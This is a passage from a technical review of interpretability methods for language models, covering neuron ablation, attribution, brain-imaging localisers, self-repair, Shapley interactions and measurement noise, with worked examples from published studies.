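The Python rows show that a group's name can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing the Python group hurt performance on JavaScript more than removing the JavaScript group did. The neurons in the JavaScript group have higher scores for JavaScript than for the other languages, but performance on JavaScript also depends on many neurons outside the group.

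Yin and colleagues also chose groups with LAPE, the method based on activation alone that had done poorly in Le and Li's tests on English, Chinese and Vietnamese. It did poorly here too, since removing its "Java" neurons raised the Java score from 49.4% to 51.5%, and removing its "JavaScript" neurons raised the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 47.1%.

### Localisers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a test called a localiser. They scan the brain while the person reads sentences and again while the person reads strings of made-up words, and keep the regions that respond more to sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same test to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For each unit they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions with Welch's t:

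t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean in each condition, s the standard deviation and n the number of stimuli. A unit with means of 1.2 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions would have a t of about 4.4. They called the 1% of units with the highest values the model's language network.

These units are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 entries, which gives 131,072 units. The network consists of about 1,310 of them, or 1%. Setting an entry to zero after some layer erases everything that the layers up to that point have added to it.

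Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral 7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still gave the usual ending when the same number of random units were removed. Across ten models, removing language units that made up just 0.125% of all units considerably lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing random units had little effect.

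In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that this damage reveals a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and just recording those values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser picked out such outliers, zeroing them would garble the output whatever their function.

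The t-value offers some protection against this, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But an outlier that reliably responds more strongly to sentences would still be selected, and a random group would contain few outliers. Using random groups matched for activation size would help settle the matter, and so would mean ablation.

The experiment doesn't show a double dissociation either. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task posed in words. Some people with aphasia can still do arithmetic, but the experiment has no equivalent case.

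They also tried localisers for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. To find units for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people think, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The expected pattern of damage appeared in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

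A larger follow-up was more discouraging. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the units the localisers picked did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the *least* active units did the most damage. In all three tests of theory of mind, removing the units picked by the mathematics localiser did more damage than removing those picked by the theory-of-mind localiser.

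Jamaa and colleagues suspect the problem lies in their materials, which included only ten stories of each kind and sums limited to addition and subtraction. A deeper problem may be that a unit can respond to a sum's difficulty without helping to solve it. Narrower contrasts may work better. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of them, and its main results hold whether the group contains 0.5%, 1% or 5% of units.

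### Forty-six tasks in six models

Attribution takes a unit's effect on the output into account from the start. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues used it to choose groups of units for 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning. In humans, each of these domains relies mainly on a different brain network.

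Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In one physical task, a torch shines on charcoal or on a steel blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social one, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. A neuron's score on a pair is

attribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient,

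which estimates how far patching in the second activation would lower the model's preference for the right answer. Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. Depending on the model, that came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task.

They then measured how far the groups for different tasks coincide:

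overlap = (neurons in both groups) / (neurons in at least one group).

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two groups of equal size with these overlaps would share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters largely matched the four domains.

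The separation is therefore a matter of degree. Two tasks in the same domain still have more than three quarters of their top neurons to themselves. And two groups of this size chosen at random would overlap by only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains have far more in common than chance would produce. (Part of the excess arises because most of the top neurons lie in the middle and later layers.)

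Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task while the model worked on a different one, and did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. An item counted as correct only if the model got both of its prompts right, so guessing would score 25%.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
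|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. The difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

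The choice of replacement values also increases the contrast. Han and colleagues used activation patching, which gives each ablated neuron the value it has on the other prompt of the pair. On a sum, this pushes the model towards a wrong answer, but it barely changes the value of a neuron for grammatical number, even if the model needs that neuron to read the question.

They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the drop within each domain shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The drops in other domains were all about 0.6 points. Zero ablation gave similar results. So ablating a domain's neurons does hurt that domain more than others, but the model can do most of these tasks without the neurons identified as most important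 for them.

The damage also becomes less specific as the groups grow. Setting the top 5% of neurons in the same model to the original replacement values lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The intact model answered correctly that the heated band pulls back less strongly and returns less fully to its original length. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made errors in grammar and word formation. When they set the physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatically but said that the heated band would return *more* closely to its original length.

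This double dissociation is memorable, but it comes from one answer to one question. It also required zeroing the top 5% of neurons, fifty times as many as in the main experiment, and groups that large are much less specific.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model to test whether the tasks themselves produce the pattern, since social tasks all mention people and physical tasks all mention objects. This model can do the language tasks (77% correct) but not the others (3% to 9%), where it scores below chance because it mostly gives the same answer to both prompts of a pair. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more in GPT-2, but the effect was about half the size of the smallest effect among the large models. Nearly all of it came from the language tasks, the only ones GPT-2 can do.

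The control shows that these prompts don't produce four domains in every network. It is less informative about why the large models have them, because attribution can find little difference between two prompts if a model processes them in nearly the same way. A model that could do half of the reasoning tasks would be a better comparison. In a separate check, Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons even after accounting for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

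Hanna and colleagues had found that language tasks shared less of their circuitry. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models, measuring how many connections between components the circuits shared, not how many neurons. The circuits for two grammatical or lexical tasks typically overlapped by 15%, only slightly more than the 11% overlap between one of those circuits and a circuit for reasoning or factual recall. But when they ran one task on another task's circuit, the circuits for language tasks worked better on other language tasks than on reasoning or recall. How modular a model appears therefore depends on what researchers compare.

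### Why the damage doesn't explain a sum

A model could add 86 and 15 by adding the last digits and carrying the one. It could also estimate that the total is about 100 and separately work out that it ends in 1, or it could have memorised the answer. In each case, some neurons would have different activations for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and those differences would affect the answer. Attribution would find those neurons, and ablating them would lower the score on this and similar problems. Han and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with any of these methods, or a mixture.

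Distinguishing between the ways a model might add numbers takes finer comparisons. If the model carries digits, switching off some neurons should disrupt 86 + 15 but not 82 + 15, which needs no carrying. An investigator would also need to know what those neurons receive from earlier ones and how later ones use their output.

The group might not contain the neurons that compute the sum. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that only promotes "101" after others have computed the total would score highly. The arithmetic tasks all have numbers as answers, and so do some of the code tasks, so part of their overlap could come from neurons that help write numbers. The controls for similarity compared the prompts but not the answers. Posing the sums as multiple-choice questions, answered with A or B, would show how much of the overlap remains when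 the answer isn't written as a number.

Similarly, if ablating some neurons stops a model from inferring that Ali is sad, those neurons could encode a belief attributed to Ali, the fact that "lost" is a negative word, or a general tendency to follow bad news with "sad".

### The transistors that only Donkey Kong needs

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers understand completely. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

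They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

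The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none is specific to one game. When a transistor is disabled, a game fails to start if its program happens to need that part, and still starts if it doesn't. The games differ in their programs, so the list of transistors each one needs reveals little about what each transistor does and probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

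Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. But none of the examples Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting that brightness.

The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, passes numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit, and saves the result. Engineers know how the output of each module involved depends on its input. Jonas and Kording consider finding where a function is located only the very first step towards this kind of knowledge. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of addition, instead of running a whole game.

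The comparison with language models holds only in part. The chip loads its games from memory, so no transistor could be specialised for a particular game. A language model loads no program except its prompt, and whatever it has learned about rubber bands is in its weights, so some of its neurons could specialise in physics. Training also allows specialisation that nobody planned, whereas a small team designed the chip to run any program.

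Han and colleagues also ran a check that the chip experiment lacks. They chose neurons using one task and predicted that switching them off would impair other tasks, and the prediction mostly held within each domain. The equivalent for the chip would be to show that the transistors needed for Donkey Kong are also needed for other games of its type but not for the rest, which Jonas and Kording did not expect to be true.

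Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor is. Their units combine many weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and nobody knows in advance what algorithm a network has learned. She considers this lack of knowledge an advantage, because researchers who know the right answer may steer their analysis towards it. They can instead check an explanation by testing new predictions derived from it. The claim that models keep physical reasoning partly separate from language has passed such a test, but nobody has derived a comparable prediction about a particular sum from the groups of neurons alone.

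The chip objection still applies to the names of the groups. Han and colleagues chose the tasks and the domains, just as Jonas and Kording chose the games. Someone who tested an adder only on games that keep score would mistake it for a scoring circuit. Similarly, the "formal reasoning" neurons may do something more general that formal tasks need more often, such as keeping track of the order of items.

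### Hallucination neurons that could have been others

A group can also be one of many that would have served equally well. In late 2025, researchers reported a small set of "hallucination neurons" whose activity indicates when a model is making up an answer and influences whether it does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim, mainly in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons.

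They had the model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart from a weighted sum of neuron measurements. Training minimised

classification error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … ),

where each w is the weight on one neuron. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with other weights are the hallucination neurons. There were nine for general-knowledge questions, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions that people had typed into a search engine.

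They worked as detectors. Given one question the model gets wrong and one it gets right, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time for general knowledge, 97% for biomedicine and 63% for the search questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Setting the nine general-knowledge neurons to zero affected the answers only slightly. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The drop also counts against switching these neurons off as a cure for hallucination. Cavus and colleagues didn't test other abilities, so the loss could reflect mild general damage.

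The selection itself was unstable. Suppose, for example, that two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 predict equally well, and the penalty is 2 in each case. If the neurons differ very slightly, a few chance features of the data determine which one gets all the weight, and the other drops out of the list. A penalty on squared weights would instead favour 1 and 1, where the penalty is 2, over 2 and 0, where it is 4.

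In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data and repeated the selection, the lists overlapped by only 45% to 69% on average. When they penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the original neurons still ranked near the top.

No neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions, but the general-knowledge and biomedical lists shared four neurons, when chance would almost never produce even one. The search and biomedical lists shared none, yet a classifier trained on the search questions ranked biomedical questions correctly 81% of the time. Information about whether the model is likely to be wrong must therefore be available from many different neurons.

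An engineer who wants an alarm for unreliable answers can use any of these lists. Claiming that hallucination comes from these particular neurons requires much more, including evidence that removing other neurons closely correlated with them wouldn't have the same effect. The ablation may also have had so little effect because those correlated neurons were all still active.

### Neurons that everything needs

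Yin and colleagues found the opposite kind of group, one whose removal does too much damage to be informative. Besides the neurons specific to one programming language, they collected those with high scores in all five languages they tested: C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. These neurons made up 0.9% of those they counted in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When they set them to zero, neither model solved a single problem in any language.

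With random groups of the same size switched off, Llama still lost between 54% and 77% of its original score, depending on the language, and Qwen lost between 49% and 69%. Without that comparison, a fall to zero would seem to show that the model's whole ability to program lies in fewer than 1% of its neurons.

One wrong token can make a program fail, so slight damage to a model can greatly lower its score on a programming test. Suppose an ablation adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token. The chance of writing a 100-token program without such a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the model would lose nearly two thirds of its score even though it still handles 99% of tokens properly. The same ablation might barely affect its score on a multiple-choice test, so drops on different kinds of tests can't be compared directly.

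Yin and colleagues conclude that the group encodes constructs common to all programming languages, such as loops. Their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the model needs these neurons to write any text. All five tests involved code, so they don't show whether the damage also affects unrelated tasks. The selection method adds to the doubt, because multiplying activation by gradient favours neurons with large activations and a strong influence on every kind of text. Asking the damaged model to continue "The quick brown fox" would be a quick first check.

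## Why ablation can misstate what a unit does

Ablating a unit shows how a model performs without it. The change in performance measures the unit's contribution to the intact model only if the other units behave as before and none of them supplies the same signal. Neither condition reliably holds in language models, because some units duplicate others and later units respond to the ablation.

### Two units, three circuits

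Two-unit OR, AND and additive circuits can all output 1 when both units are on. In the OR circuit, one active unit is enough, so removing either unit alone changes nothing, while removing both takes the output to 0. In the AND circuit, both units must be on, so removing either one takes the output to 0. In the additive circuit, each unit supplies 0.5 of the output.

Someone who ablates one unit at a time and adds up the effects gets 0 for the OR circuit, 2 for the AND circuit and 1 for the additive circuit, though the output was 1 in all three. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, corrects these totals. It averages a unit's contribution over every order in which one could remove the units:

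Shapley value = average over all orders of (output just before the unit goes − output just after).

Two units can be removed in two orders. In the OR circuit, removing the first unit leaves the output unchanged and removing the second eliminates it, so each unit's average effect across the two orders is 0.5. In the AND circuit, removing the first unit eliminates the output and removing the second has no further effect, so each unit's average is again 0.5. The units of the additive circuit also score 0.5.

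*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) calculates this value for attention heads, and *Neuron Shapley* (2020) calculates it for single neurons. The scores divide credit sensibly, since a unit that never affects the output gets 0 and two interchangeable units get the same score. But averaging over orders discards how a unit's effect depends on whether the other is present, and that dependence distinguishes the three circuits.

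A different combination of the same measurements keeps that information:

interaction = output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither.

| Measurement | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when one unit goes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when both go | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise when one unit returns to a circuit with both off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
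| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A negative interaction indicates that the units can substitute for each other, and a positive one that they need each other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interpretation can fail with more than two units. Its example has three units, each on or off at random, and an output of 1 when an odd number of them are on. Randomizing any one unit makes the output correct only half the time, and randomizing the other two as well makes it no less accurate. If the third unit is already random, the interaction between the first two is therefore 0, although the output depends on all three.

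Aghilar and colleagues give each unit three scores. Uniqueness is the improvement the unit brings in the least favourable combination of other units. Redundancy is how much more it brings on its own than in that worst case, and synergy is how much more it brings in the best case than on its own. A unit in the OR circuit has a redundancy of 1 and a unit in the AND circuit has a synergy of 1, with all their other scores zero. Calculating the scores exactly requires testing every combination of units. They could test all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in a GPT-2 circuit, but twenty heads would have more than a million.

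The third row of the table corresponds to the earlier test for sufficiency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, when searching for a circuit one component at a time, disrupting components in a working run finds all the parts of an AND-like circuit but misses interchangeable parts of an OR-like one. Restoring components in a disrupted run does the reverse. Most methods for finding circuits only disrupt components, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), so published circuits probably leave out many units that have a substitute.

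### Self-repair

Both units in the OR circuit are active from the start, but in a language model, a substitute may contribute little until an ablation removes the unit it can replace.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the intact model, the logit of "Mary" is 2.57 higher than that of "John". Ablating all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

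In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. When they removed a whole layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that some late MLP blocks normally reduce the score of the leading token. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that such self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause, and they identified two partial causes.

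One reason ablation can misstate what a unit does is that the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. Removing a large contribution usually makes the stream vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If the vector's length falls from 10 to 8, every other contribution grows by a quarter, even though no other unit's activation has changed.

Rushing and Nanda's second cause is a set of neurons that counteract an earlier component. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the head removes the 3.0, but the neuron then no longer subtracts its 1.5, so the logit falls by only 1.5. The experiment correctly measures the effect of losing the head, but it would be wrong to infer that the head writes only 1.5 or that a reserve unit has supplied the other 1.5.

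A true reserve would behave differently. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a unit that does nothing at all. No score based only on those measurements can then distinguish the two, which rules out single ablations and most attribution methods. Their alternative is to measure every candidate twice:

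growth = effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main units − effect of ablating it in the intact model.

In the OR circuit, ablating the second unit has an effect of 0 while the first unit is present and 1 after the first is removed, so the growth is 1. In the AND circuit, removing the first unit reduces the effect of ablating the second from 1 to 0, so the growth is −1.

One experiment removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The ranking still can't be used without further tests, because its average precision was 0.56, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

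Damage of any kind might also make the remaining heads matter more. To check this, Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. With those sets removed, the documented backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, which is below chance. The backups therefore seem to be specific to the name movers.

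### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the units that appear to compensate for an ablated unit were already working in the intact model, but in the opposite direction. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the model detects the loss and brings in a replacement.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, the researchers found a core of one or two neurons that contributed heavily to the answer. They then set the activations of these core neurons to a series of values and measured how units in later layers responded.

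They express each value as a dose, λ. If the core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, m is the midpoint between the two, and v is the value the researchers put in, then

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the activations are 4 and 2, for example, setting the neuron to their midpoint, 3, is a dose of 0, and setting it to 0 is a dose of −3, far beyond anything either statement would produce. If they are 4 and 3.5, setting it to 0 is a dose of −15. Zero ablation is therefore a very different intervention in the two pairs. Mean ablation has the same problem when the contrast within a pair is small, and in these models its doses reached a magnitude of 5.1.

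To measure a later unit's contribution E at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced that unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how far the lead of the correct verdict fell. A positive E means the unit supports the correct verdict. They found that E follows roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. For example, a unit might have an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −2.

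| Dose to the core | State of the core | The later unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −1 |
| 0.5 | Signal halved | 0 |
| 0 | No difference between true and false | 1 |
| −1 | Partner's value | 3 |

If we compare only the first and third rows, the unit works against the correct answer before the ablation and supports it afterward, so it looks like a backup that has just switched on. But the two numbers that describe the unit are the same in every row, and only the signal from the core has changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

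Neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral 7B is a real counterweight. Its own contribution is −0.39 and its γ is −0.40, so it lowers the correct verdict's lead by about 0.79 in the intact model and has almost no effect once the core has its partner's value. Unlike the invented unit, it barely supports the verdict even then, so it compensates by no longer lowering the lead.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the cores. Most were MLP neurons, and the others were parts of attention heads or particular combinations of neurons. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the directions they checked.

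They also found evidence in the weights alone. γ tended to be larger when a core neuron's output vector more closely matched the vectors through which a later direction receives its input, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the connection exists before any ablation, but it doesn't show whether γ is positive or negative.

These findings have considerable limits. The main experiments cover one task and one token of output. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their output vectors promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the straight line no longer fits. Even before that point, a slightly curved line predicted responses at intermediate doses better, so the evidence for a smooth response rather than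 a sudden switch is stronger than the evidence for a straight line.

In their test on GPT-2 small, a change to two of the name movers could reach ten heads in the name circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far, with a γ of −0.89, was a head that other researchers already knew to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The ten also included seven backup heads, of which five had small but reliable slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13, and two had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

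So at least some "dormant" backups are weakly active in the intact model, and researchers may have missed this because they compared only two states. But the results don't exclude true reserves, which have no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such units would fall outside their law.

Another experiment makes a single explanation less plausible. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, while the contribution from backup heads grew. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The contribution from the suppressing heads again rose, but the contribution from the backup heads didn't.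 The backup heads must therefore respond to something that reaches them indirectly. A straight-line law could still describe that response, since it covers all routes from the core, but the suppressing and backup heads evidently respond to different parts of the loss.

### Neurons too weak to measure one at a time

Some ablations appear to have no effect because the effect is smaller than the measurement error. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, examined this problem in four small models that solve school mathematics problems step by step. Pruning means deleting parts of a model so that it takes less computation to run, and it requires knowing what the model can do without.

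In all four models, the reasoning usually contained the answer before the model wrote its final answer, so the model only had to copy it. The loss on the answer tokens was close to zero, and very few attention heads seemed to matter by that measure. Many more seemed to matter when the loss was measured on the reasoning tokens. Mishra tested both measures by removing the heads that each ranked lowest. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models were 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate when the heads were chosen using answer tokens than when they were chosen using reasoning tokens. Results for the two larger models varied too much to show whether the same was true of them.

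The work on neurons covers only one model family, whose smallest model has 250,880 MLP neurons. By making a sham change about the size of a rounding error, Mishra found that the smallest effect the measurement could detect was 0.0001 in average loss per token. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that.

Mishra also calculated the importance of neurons separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings.

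| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Above 100 neurons, the correlation stayed over 0.8. Even a carefully calculated ranking of single neurons by this measure would therefore be almost entirely noise.

For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra then compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 groups, so the model performed worse without those neurons. The individual effects summed to a negative number in all 50 groups, which would suggest that the model performs better without them. The two measures therefore had opposite signs in 90% of the groups.

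Even without measurement error, the effects of removing neurons one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them all together. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a value that starts at 0, and the loss is the squared distance between that value and 6. With all ten active, the value is 10 and the loss is 16. Removing one neuron lowers the loss to 9, a change of −7, so the ten individual effects sum to −70. Removing all ten raises the loss to 36, a change of +20.

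Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation between neurons. But adding positive and negative effects already accounts for cancellation, so a difference between the sum and the group effect has to come from interactions, like the one in this example, or from errors. Errors are a serious possibility. If every single-neuron measurement were too low by 0.00002, a fifth of the floor, the sum for a group would be too low by 0.002. A consistent error would also explain why the sum was negative in all 50 groups, which is suspicious. Mishra's fast method of estimating single-neuron effects failed its validation test, with a rank correlation of 0.65 against real ablations. The finding that single-neuron effects were too small to rank seems more secure than the explanation of why they didn't add up to the group effect.

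### How one neuron can still carry half a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They paired a true statement with a false one and, for each, gave one neuron in Llama 3 8B the value it had on the other. This reduced the correct verdicts' combined lead across the two statements from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 52.7%. In the other three models, two neurons accounted for 53.9% to 56.6% of the lead.

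The two results are compatible, partly because Mishra's median describes a typical neuron, while Ahmad and colleagues looked for exceptional ones. If one of Llama 3 8B's neurons accounted for half of a verdict and nearly all the others had no measurable effect on it, the median effect would still be close to zero.

The outputs also differ in length. A true-or-false verdict depends on a single token, so a neuron for truth and falsity has its whole effect on that token. A mathematical solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and the loss averages over all of them. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.04 on one of 500 tokens, the average would rise by 0.00008, which is below Mishra's floor, even though the neuron might be important at that step.

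Ahmad and colleagues got these figures by giving the core neurons the value for the opposite answer, a dose of −1, not by removing them. Setting the neurons to the midpoint would move them only half as far and would probably have a smaller effect. The models still gave the correct verdict at a dose of −1, so "over half" is a share of the lead, not of the answers. Anthropic's example of a fact spread over many neurons showed why the remainder can be enough for a correct verdict.

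### Easy to insert, hard to remove

A group of units can also appear unimportant when researchers remove it and influential when they insert it elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) studied how BERT represents the difference between human and AI writing. They recorded 9,216 numbers for each text, 768 from each of 12 layers, and trained a separate classifier to decide from a weighted sum of these numbers whether a human or an AI wrote the text. They trained a second classifier with a penalty that pushed it to use few numbers, and it selected between 53 and 92 of them. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are entries of BERT's hidden states, not MLP neurons.

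Replacing the selected group's values with averages lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points on texts from five AI models and by 1.06 points on texts from a sixth, Cohere's Command. Replacing the group's values on human texts with its values from AI texts changed the classifier's label to AI for 1.07% to 8.15% of the human texts. These shares are small, but they are 10 to 16 times as large as those for random groups of the same size.

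Blicharz and Grunwald plausibly conclude that the information is redundant, so when the selected numbers are missing, the classifier can reach the same verdict from the thousands of others. This isn't self-repair, because they changed the numbers after BERT had produced them and the classifier only adds them up, so no later unit could respond to the change.

The two tests give different results partly because inserting values changes the group's contribution more than averaging does. Suppose a positive score means AI and a human text scores −1.5, of which the selected group contributes −1. The group contributes +1 on AI texts and averages 0 overall. Replacing its values with averages raises the score to −0.5, so the text is still classified as human. Inserting its values from an AI text raises the score to 0.5, so the text is classified as AI. Ahmad and colleagues would call these doses of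 0 and −1. The results are also measured differently, since new mistakes and corrected ones offset each other in accuracy, while the insertion test counted every human text that the classifier reclassified.

### Checks an investigator can run

Before interpreting a weak effect, an investigator can check whether the experiment could have detected it. To do this, they compare the ablation with a sham change and rank the units separately on each half of the data. If the two rankings disagree, ablating larger groups of units or measuring an output closer to the unit's supposed function may give a stable result. It also helps to check that the intact model's loss on the chosen tokens isn't already close to zero because the answer appears earlier in the text.

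The next check is to disrupt the unit in a working run and restore it in a disrupted one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) subtracts the recovery from the disruption and calls the difference the redundancy gap. The gap is 1 for a unit in the AND circuit, −1 in the OR circuit and 0 in the additive one. A negative gap can therefore reveal that a unit has a substitute, even if the substitute hasn't been identified. In the model studied in that paper, the gap was large and positive in layers 20 to 23, peaking at about 0.39, so the components in those layers were more necessary than sufficient.

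To identify the substitute, an investigator has to ablate units together. Testing every pair is possible for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which form 10,296 pairs, but the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this work if the investigator already suspects which units are mainly responsible. The investigator should also apply the method to other sets of units whose removal does similar damage.

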